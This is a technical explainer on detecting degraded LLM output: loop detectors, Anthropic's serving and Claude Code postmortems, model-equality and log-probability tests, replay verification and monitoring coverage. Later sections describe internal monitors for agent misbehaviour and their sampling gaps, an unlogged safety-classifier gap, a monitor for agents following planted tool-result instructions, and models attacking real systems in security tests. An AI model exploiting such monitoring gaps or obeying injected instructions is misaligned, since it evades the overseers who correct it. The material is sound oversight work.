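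*Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for repeated patterns of neuron activity inside the model. For each token, the detector records which neurons are active across all layers and finds the most similar pattern elsewhere in the response. In loops, on average, more than 95% of the neurons were in the same state as in the best match, compared with about 85% in healthy text. A small neural network uses these similarities to classify the response. Across six open models, it was 95.2% accurate and falsely flagged 2.6% of healthy responses.

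The studies measured different things:

| Study | Decoding | Test cases | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Temperature 0 and 0.6 | Paragraphs of reasoning | 78% to 94% accuracy |
| *Circular Reasoning* | Greedy | Equal numbers of looping and healthy responses | 64% to 76% early warning, 24% to 34% false alarms |
| Yu and colleagues | Temperature 0 | Loops from inputs selected because they cause them, plus healthy responses | 95.2% accuracy, 2.6% false alarms |
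| De Negri and colleagues, frozen probes | Temperature 0.7 | Naturally occurring loops, 3% to 9% of responses | 99% to 100% detection, 26% to 66% early warning, about 5% false alarms |

These figures can't be used to rank the detectors. Accuracy depends on how common loops are. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 96.8% accurate on the main Apertus test, higher than the figure Yu and colleagues report. Classifying a paragraph inside a loop is also a different task from warning about a whole response. Greedy decoding makes loops more common and may make them easier to recognise, because no random draw interrupts the pattern.

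Definitions of early warning also differ. *Circular Reasoning* counts a warning as early if it comes before a text rule locates the start of repetition, whereas De Negri and colleagues measure from the first copy, which a person marks. None of the three earlier studies fixed a false-alarm limit in advance and then measured alarms against a marked onset.

It is unclear how early a probe can give a useful warning. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), De Negri and colleagues tested a probe that reads a reasoning model's activations after 150 tokens and predicts whether the model will fail to reach an answer. Its AUROC was 0.61 on one model, only modestly better than chance. The signal might reflect a poor grasp of the problem or an unproductive strategy chosen at the start, but the experiment doesn't show which.

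### Cases the tests left out

The near-perfect detection rates come from test conditions that make detection easy for any monitor. Only 23 of the responses that reached the token limit were healthy, so the tests included few long, healthy answers that a monitor could mistake for loops. A monitor that relies partly on length could flag many normal answers from a reasoning model. The three models in the main study have 7 to 8 billion parameters and were not trained to reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to much larger models or to reasoning models.

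De Negri and colleagues also did not test whether their probes can distinguish loops from legitimate repetition. They counted a response with thirty requested copies of a sentence as healthy, but reported no separate false-alarm rate for such cases. The rate could be much higher on handwriting sheets, long lists or repetitive code than the overall rate of about 5% in the main test. Text statistics have the same weakness, so an operator would need to test either kind of monitor on the repetitive tasks its users request.

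The labels also counted loops that ended before the token limit as healthy, so a monitor that caught one would have been marked as raising a false alarm. Such loops may be more common in services that penalise repeated tokens. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) tested a penalty that grows each time a token recurs. In Qwen3-8B, loops still took hold, in one case as late as the 86th repetition, before the penalty became strong enough to break them. A user would have seen dozens of useless copies, but the probes' labels would have counted the response as healthy.

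## Serving faults and tests against a reference model

The loops in these experiments came from the models themselves, but a fault in the serving system can also degrade a sound model's output. That system chooses a server for each request, assembles the text the model receives, runs the computation and picks each token. A fault in any of these steps can make answers worse even though the model's weights have not changed since it passed its tests.

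### Misrouted requests and stray characters

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this happened to the company's Claude models. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs) and aims for the same quality on all three. For about a week in late August 2025, three unrelated faults were active at once.

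The earliest fault was a routing error. From August 5, the system sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would allow inputs of up to a million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary short requests, although the postmortem doesn't explain why. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

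About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A low rate per request can affect many users because a programming session involves many requests. At 0.8%, someone who sends 50 independent requests has a one-in-three chance that at least one goes to the wrong server. Real requests weren't independent, because once a wrong server had handled a request, the follow-ups tended to go to the same server. As a result, some users got one poor answer after another while others had no trouble.

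On August 25, a misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPU servers began occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. People writing in English could get Thai or Chinese characters, and programmers could get code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. A check for unexpected writing systems would have caught the Thai characters but not the syntax errors, and a confidence statistic might have missed both.

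### How the top-k fault arose

The remaining fault made some servers discard the most probable token. Claude's servers pick each token from the most probable ones, typically those that make up the top 99% or 99.9% of the probability (nucleus sampling), so they first have to find those tokens. Claude is too large for one chip, so the candidates are spread across many chips, and sorting them all takes time. Anthropic used a faster operation called approximate top-k, which finds the $k$ highest values but may get some of the lowest ones wrong. Those errors should hardly matter because the server rarely picks those tokens.

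In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which they should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the cause to a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computes token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the chip's vector processor works natively with 32 bits. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most probable.

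A simplified example, not Anthropic's actual code, shows how a token can disappear this way. Suppose one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.4008 in 32 bits, while another uses 16 bits, where the nearest available value is about 0.4004. If the server then discards every token below 0.4008, it discards the most probable one.

On August 26, 2025, engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem. They also removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a separate compiler bug in approximate top-k. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

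A serving fault that excludes the most likely token does more damage when the other candidates are much less likely. Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. Without "Paris", the server must pick from tokens that share the remaining 3%. If the best token had 40% and the next had 35%, the replacement would be nearly as good, and a reader couldn't spot the fault. An activation monitor can't detect the wrong choice at that step in either case. A confidence statistic could detect the missing "Paris" if the service records the model's original probabilities, because any replacement would have a negative log-probability of at least 3.5.

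Anthropic confirmed the bug on its Haiku 3.5 model, and user reports about Opus 3 were consistent with it. Engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use.

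### Why detection took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a trial release to a small group of users. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary enough between runs to hide a small decline. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer can pass a response with a wrong token in the middle.

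Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. The symptoms and their rates also differed between platforms, and the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load balancing change.

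InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. He pointed to the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code individually, and objected that Anthropic's remedy was simply more evaluations. His objection is fair for the top-k fault. A unit test could compare the approximate operation with an exact one across many batch sizes, and Anthropic's own demonstration of the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, but the test would have to run under the conditions that trigger the bug. A unit test of one server's code would not have caught the misrouting, because the error was in the choice of server.

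### Lost reasoning in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, but this time the models and the servers running them were working normally. That April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to changes in Claude Code and two related products.

On March 4, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. Better monitoring wouldn't have prevented this, since the company knew about the loss in quality and misjudged how much users would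 mind.

A bug introduced on March 26 was harder to find. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer to it later in a task. The service also caches the processed conversation, which makes the next request faster and less expensive. After an hour without activity, the cached copy is gone and the service has to process the conversation again. Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning at that point to reduce the cost of resuming.

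The program should have done this once per resumed session, but it repeated the deletion on every later turn and kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. Claude kept working with a shrinking record of why it had chosen its actions, which according to Anthropic made it seem "forgetful and repetitive". The repeated deletions also prevented the service from reusing its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

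The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later had two models review the faulty code with the related code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

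On April 16, Anthropic also added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. When complaints continued, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The drop's appearance in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though it's still possible because only one evaluation showed it. The earlier tests hadn't detected the drop because none of their evaluations was sensitive to the change.

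### Grok's word salad

Around August 19, 2026, some users of Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), began receiving strings of unrelated words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) quotes a reply to a request for a PDF that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". The words are all ordinary English and no phrase repeats, so neither a script check nor an n-gram count would flag the text. A model judge should easily classify it as nonsense.

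The company's status page reportedly showed normal operation at the time, but the evidence is weak. The American Bazaar quotes what it calls a company statement, which described the problem as a rare glitch and said the page listed no incidents. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* attributes the description of the glitch to a reply from the Grok account and warns that a chatbot is a poor source on its own malfunctions. TechCrunch, which reported the problem first, couldn't reproduce it. The cause and the number of affected users are unknown.

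The status page may well have missed the fault, because a server that quickly returns nonsense can look healthy to a tool that measures only errors and response times. A complete outage is easier to detect. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the status page did record Grok's three-and-a-half-hour outage on September 3.

### User reports as a detector

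In both cases, user complaints led Anthropic to discover the problems. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. The 2026 postmortem says that reports with specific, reproducible examples ultimately let engineers find the problems.

Users have some advantages over an automatic monitor. They know what they asked for, and regular users remember how well the model handled similar requests before. They also encounter situations that nobody at the company thought to test, such as returning to a project after a long break. If a user submits a bad conversation as feedback, engineers may also be able to read it without the usual privacy restrictions.

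The main drawback is delay. The misrouting began on August 5, but Anthropic didn't deploy a fix until September 4. In 2026, the company began investigating complaints in early March and resolved the last issue on April 20. In both cases, the early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual level of complaints. If a service receives about 20 complaints on an ordinary day and a new fault adds four, the total of 24 is well within normal daily variation.

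Complaints are more useful if the operator can sort them by model, hardware platform, software version and time, because a fault that affects a small share of all users may stand out within one group. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect the complaints it saw online with its recent changes. Sorting doesn't help with wrong answers that users fail to recognise, because users don't report them.

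### Fixed prompts in production

An operator can look for quiet degradation by sending the same prompts to the live service at regular intervals and scoring the answers. If a model has answered 408 for 17 × 24 in every previous test and now often answers 418, the operator can see that its output has changed, which a single answer wouldn't show. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running such tests continuously rather than only before a release. In its example, a travel assistant is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. It does so for months, then starts to ignore the instruction after an unannounced model update. The software reports no error, and the company finds out weeks later from falling satisfaction scores.

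Test requests have to take the same route as real users' requests, because a test sent directly to a healthy server can't detect misrouting. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors. Even then, a small test may never reach an affected server if the fault involves fewer than one request in a hundred.

The prompts also need to cover the conditions in which a fault occurs. A set of single questions would have missed the caching bug, because finding it required starting a task, leaving the session idle for more than an hour, resuming it and checking whether Claude could still give the reasons for its earlier decisions.

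Some methods look for any change in behaviour instead of scoring answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same set of ordinary prompts for all services and compares the answers over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, a method that focuses on the first output token. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most probable, because a tiny change in the model can then change the answer. For example, if two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 51% at temperature 1, but to 99% at temperature 0.01. However, the tester must find suitable prompts for each service in advance.

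### Comparing two samples of answers

A model with random sampling gives different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two answers doesn't show that anything has changed. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for users who can see only a service's output. The reference answers can come from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date.

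The test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia, and collect an average of ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the service. Use the same temperature and maximum length for both.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the average number of matches between two reference answers, between two service answers, and between a reference answer and a service answer.
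4. Add the two averages within each source and subtract twice the average between the sources.
5. Pool all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times to find out how large the result can be by chance.
6. Raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a result at least as large as the real one.

For a single prompt, the calculation in step 4 is

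$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $P$ is the reference, $Q$ is the service and $\bar{k}$ is the average number of matching positions. If answers from the same source match at 30 positions on average and answers from different sources at 22, then $D = 30 + 30 - 44 = 16$. If the service runs the same model in the same way, all three averages should be similar and $D$ should be close to zero.

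The power of a test is its detection rate when the two sources differ. Gao and colleagues measured power on five open models, using altered versions that included watermarked output and quantized weights. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and can reduce quality. With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower for 16-bit weights, which the researchers accepted as a legitimate way to run a model because they are so common.

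They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Some differed more from Meta's published weights than a different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and none of its services were flagged. The paper discloses this connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

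*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power stayed below 20% for quantized versions of smaller models and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also found large differences between separate copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider. An operator should therefore measure the test's power on deliberately altered copies of its own model before relying on the 77.4% figure.

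A detected difference also doesn't prove that answers have become worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the size of the difference and the gap in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.39$). An operator can use the test to decide when to investigate, but needs a scored set of tasks to establish whether quality has dropped.

### Tracking token probabilities

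Some services return the probabilities of the leading candidates along with each token, and these contain far more information than the token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and request one token of output. They repeat this several times at each of two dates and average the log-probability of every candidate token. Their measure of change is

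$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ at the two dates and $n$ is the number of candidates. As in the previous test, random divisions of the pooled samples show how large $S$ can be by chance. The repetition is necessary because even an unchanged model gives slightly different probabilities from one request to the next, depending on which chip handles the request and what else is in the batch.

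To compare methods, the researchers altered each of five open models in 58 ways, from training it for one more step to removing large numbers of weights.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | \$332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | \$146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | \$0.14 |

The uncertainty ranges for the algebra questions and log-probability tracking overlap, so it is unclear whether one is more accurate, but tracking costs less than 1/2,000 as much. All three methods had difficulty with low-rank adapters, the small weight corrections described earlier. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned the log-probabilities that tracking needs.

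Chauvin and colleagues used the method to check 189 services every hour for more than four months. They found 11 likely changes among the 71 services of one provider, Chutes, and 9 among the 14 services of another, Fireworks. The method doesn't show what caused a change or whether it affected quality. An outside user can't tell a planned update from a fault unless the provider announces its updates. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that providers often change their models without explicit notice, so published evaluations may describe a different version from the one in use.

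Log-probability tracking also misses some serving faults. If a service reports probabilities calculated before it picks the token, the top-k fault doesn't change them. The caching bug wouldn't have changed them either, because a one-letter prompt contains no earlier reasoning for the bug to drop.

### Replaying responses on a reference copy

An operator that has the model's weights can check individual responses more closely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that runs a finished response through a trusted copy of the model and determines which token the service should have picked at each position.

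This is possible because the randomness in sampling comes from a number called a seed. In a common method of sampling, the server uses the seed to generate a random value for each candidate token, multiplies the values by the temperature, adds them to the model's scores and picks the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can generate the same random values. It then calculates

$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

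where $\ell$ is a token's score in the reference copy, $g$ is its random value, $T$ is the temperature, $\hat{t}$ is the token the verifier would pick and $t^*$ is the one the service picked. If both picked the same token, $\delta$ is zero. Suppose the verifier's choice has a total of 8.20. If the service picked a token with a total of 8.19, ordinary rounding differences could explain it. If it picked a Thai character with a total of 1.30, $\delta$ is 6.90 and something has probably gone wrong. The verifier limits extreme values and averages $\delta$ over many tokens before it raises an alarm.

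More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. Comparing whole responses word for word would not work as well, because one small rounding difference can change the rest of the response. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one large model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with greedy decoding, produced 80 different outputs. The verifier avoids this problem by processing the service's own text at every position. It can also process all positions in parallel, which is faster than generating the response again.

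The method distinguished 4-bit quantized models from the originals with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 output tokens, and it detected simulated bugs and sampling errors. It should therefore detect the top-k fault well, since a missing "Paris" would produce a large $\delta$. But averaging can hide a fault that affects only a few tokens, and the researchers suggest giving more weight to rare large differences when looking for such bugs.

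They also developed a version that compares compressed activations and needs only two output tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. Like any activation monitor, it can't check how the service picked its tokens.

Replay would not have revealed the caching bug if the verifier had received the same shortened conversation as the model, because the reference copy would have matched every token. To detect the missing reasoning, the operator would have had to compare the text sent to the model with the full conversation that the product should have sent.

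If the trusted copy runs on the same type of chip with the same compiler as the service, both may have the same bug and produce the same wrong token, so the comparison would miss it. Using different hardware reduces that risk but introduces more harmless numerical differences, which can hide small faults. With one model, Karvonen and colleagues had trouble distinguishing temperature 1.1 from 1.0 when their set of acceptable systems included two types of Nvidia processor. Detection was much better when the service and the verifier used the same type.

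## How monitoring coverage is measured

A replay check can reveal a wrong token only in the responses the operator replays. Monitoring coverage therefore has two measures. Traffic coverage is the share of requests that the monitor examines. Failure coverage is the share of failures in that examined traffic that the monitor detects, measured separately for each kind of failure.

Traffic coverage is the share of requests a monitor examines, and failure coverage is the share of failures it detects among those requests. If failures are equally common in the requests it skips, the share of all failures caught is at most the product of the two. It can be lower because a later filter or a tired reviewer may dismiss a correct alarm. For example, a monitor that examines 25% of requests and detects 90% of the loops among them catches at most 22.5% of all loops. A perfect detector would raise that limit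 only to 25%, while running the existing detector on every request would raise it to 90%. The same monitor may be unable to detect wrong answers, in which case examining more requests won't help it find them.

Failures are often spread unevenly across requests. Suppose half of a service's requests are short chats and half are long reasoning tasks, and 90% of the loops occur in the reasoning tasks. A monitor that examines only the chats has 50% traffic coverage but can catch at most 10% of the loops.

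### A gap that raised no alarms

Gaps in traffic coverage can last for months because unexamined traffic, like healthy traffic, raises no alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

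The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off logging along with blocking, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". If logging had stayed on, reviewers could have noticed the problem.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review filled the gap in traffic coverage, but its result still depends on Sonnet 5's failure coverage, because reading flagged transcripts can't show how many harmful ones the model missed.

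According to The Next Web, Anthropic's previous risk report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A coverage percentage based on the company's list of systems would therefore have left them out of the total. An operator can look for such gaps by comparing the number of requests each system served with the number its monitor examined. The count of served requests has to come from a record that the monitoring settings can't switch off, such as billing data.

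### Published coverage figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published coverage figures for their employees' use of models. These monitors look for misbehaviour by AI agents rather than degraded output, but the figures show how much a coverage percentage depends on what it counts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, describes two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6, that cover most internal users:

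| What the monitor reads | Traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning | The most common agent software | All |
| Output with extended reasoning | Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompt and output | Steps in the most common agent software where the model acts through a tool | 25% |
| Prompt and output | Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Prompt and output | All traffic, as an extra sample | 0.02% |

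The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags.

A 25% sample of steps covers more than a quarter of an agent's work because the prompt for each step normally contains the earlier ones. If the monitor samples steps independently, it has a 94% chance ($1-0.75^{10}$) of examining at least one of ten steps. Anthropic says that, for this reason, the monitor covers the majority of prompts from the most common agent software. A single-answer chat has no later steps, so a 25% sample would miss a loop there three times out of four.

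Anthropic compares the missing coverage to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall", where recall means the detection rate. The comparison works for random sampling, where every failure has the same chance of selection, but not for traffic that the operator always leaves out, because a fault confined to that traffic will never reach the monitor. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August description, in which it says that the 0.02% sample "is not consistent" and that the monitoring excludes some non-coding use. Zvi also notes that the monitoring skips steps in which the model uses no tool, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. That may be reasonable for sabotage, but a repetition loop in an ordinary answer involves no tool, so an operator who reused the same selection to look for loops would miss it.

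On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. According to IT Brief Australia, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic remains unmonitored, most of it from custom or local setups. A gap that small has little effect on how many faults monitoring catches overall, unless a fault occurs only in those setups.

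### A high AUROC with no detections

Failure coverage depends on the threshold, and a monitor can have a high AUROC but perform badly at a strict threshold. Suppose 8 of 100 healthy responses score higher than every failing response, and the other 92 score lower than every failing response. The failing response has the higher score in 92% of pairs of one failing and one healthy response, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags at most five of the healthy responses must be higher than every failing response's score, so the monitor detects no failures.

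Gao tested a monitor that read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent just after the agent received a tool result containing planted instructions. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Gao ran each test case ten times. The monitor's AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt failed.

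Looser thresholds raised too many false alarms. A version of the monitor that read only the last token was supposed to raise false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but it did so in 14 of the 75 test cases that contained a safe attempt (18.7%). When Gao combined it with a text monitor, the rate was 20.0%. Gao set the thresholds using 100 separate cases. If those had been drawn from the same population as the test cases, a result as bad as 14 in 75 would have had a probability of only about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed in some way.

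Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general. At the 5% setting, adding activations to a text monitor raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for upcoming refusals. The result of 0 out of 38 comes from a secondary analysis of one model, with two fewer cases than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. Treating ten attempts as one case suits a system that retries its tasks, but not one that tries only once. Gao also didn't measure the cost of reviewing alarms, and none of the tests involved loops or garbled text.

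### False alarms add up over repeated checks

A monitor often checks the same response or task several times. If each check has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each check has a 5% chance of flagging a passage, the chance of at least one flag is 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. Checks of the same text are rarely independent, because a passage that looks suspicious once will often look suspicious again. Without independence, the chance of at least one flag over ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

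To keep the false alarm rate at 5% over ten independent checks, an operator can allow only about 0.5% per check. It is safer to set the threshold using the highest score from each healthy response, as De Negri and colleagues did for loops, because this accounts for any dependence between the checks within a response. Ten responses in one conversation still give ten chances of a false alarm, so an operator who counts interrupted conversations should set the threshold on whole conversations.

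### How many healthy cases a threshold needs

Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ healthy cases. If 5% of all healthy cases score above some level, the chance that none of the $m$ does is $0.95^m$. That chance first falls below 5% at $m = 59$. With 59 independent healthy cases, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future ones will set off an alarm. Gao gives the general formula for a limit $\alpha$ and a permitted chance of error $\delta$:

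$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

At the same confidence, a 10% limit needs 29 cases and a 1% limit needs 299. These are the minimums for setting a threshold, and they don't indicate how many failures it will catch.

The cases have to be independent. In Gao's test of a web-browsing agent, the test runs alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but steps from the same kind of task resemble each other. Only 23 independent healthy task types remained for setting the threshold, too few for even a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao warns against reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero. The same caution applies to loop tests, because multiple answers to one prompt are not independent.

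Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set thresholds for monitors that check a response step by step as the model writes it. A second model gives each step a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The researchers count a false alarm if this happens anywhere in a healthy response, so repeated checks are already part of the calculation. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

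$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of healthy responses, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of them that the threshold flags and $\epsilon$ is the limit. With 99 healthy responses and a 5% limit, the threshold may flag at most four.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average across sets of healthy responses, so the threshold from any single set can still produce a rate above the limit. For a 5% limit, the rule needs at least 19 responses. The researchers also tested a stricter rule that keeps each threshold's false-alarm rate within the limit with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, it again requires 59 responses. Both rules assume that future requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and Gao's result of 18.7% shows what can happen if they don't.

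In tests on mathematics problems, both rules kept false alarms within their limits and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, on average. *E-valuator* (2025), a more complex method that learns how the scores are distributed at each step, caught at least as many wrong solutions as the stricter rule, but flagged them later.

These tests are relevant to degradation that is hard to notice, because a wrong solution can be perfectly fluent. Schirmer and colleagues compared a verifier trained to score mathematical steps with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra model. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the verifier's scores caught more than 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about 50%. Few services could accept so many false alarms. The verifier also adds computation at every step and works only for tasks it can check.

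### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on how common the failure is. If a share $\pi$ of responses fail, the monitor's detection rate is $d$ and its false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

In the main test on the Apertus model, 3.2% of responses looped. For 10,000 responses at that rate, a monitor that detects every loop and has a 5% false-alarm rate raises 320 real alarms and 484 false ones, so about 40% are real. Rarer failures lower the share quickly, even with perfect detection:

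| Share of responses that fail | Precision at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 40% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

Low precision matters a lot if people have to read every flagged response, but less if a flag only triggers something harmless, such as a second automatic check. At Anthropic, the two monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of normal internal traffic, while researchers could read about 50 transcripts a week, so the company puts a second automatic stage between the monitors and the researchers. This stage removes 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads both prompt and output.

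A second stage can also discard real failures, so the overall catch rate must also be multiplied by the share of real alarms that stage keeps. With 25% traffic coverage, a 90% detection rate and a second stage that keeps 80% of real alarms, staff learn of 18% of failures. Zvi reports that in the August version, the second stage cut false positives about 185-fold but lost most of the true positives in two of the tests.

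### Estimating what nobody flagged

An operator can't tell from alarms alone how many failures a monitor missed, but can estimate the number by reading a random sample of unflagged responses, planting known failures, or comparing two detection methods.

A random audit is the simplest. If a share $p$ of unflagged responses are failures, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

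$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is the upper limit at 95% confidence when the sample contains no failures. If staff read 300 unflagged responses and find nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a service with a million unflagged responses, that allows up to 10,000 missed failures. To bring the limit down to 300, they would have to read 10,000 responses without finding a failure.

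Random audits work poorly for very rare events. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, is about three incidents in which models attacked real systems during security tests. The earliest went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and started the review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including at least one of the three. Reviewers would have had to sample about 89,000 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

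Operators can improve their chances of finding failures by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. They can then weight each group's results by its share of traffic to estimate the overall rate. Suppose 2% of responses reach the token limit, and 120 of 150 sampled from that group are loops. Loops that reach the limit then make up about 1.6% of all responses. If another 150 responses sampled from the remaining traffic contain no failures, the failure rate there could still be 2%, so most of the uncertainty comes from this larger group.

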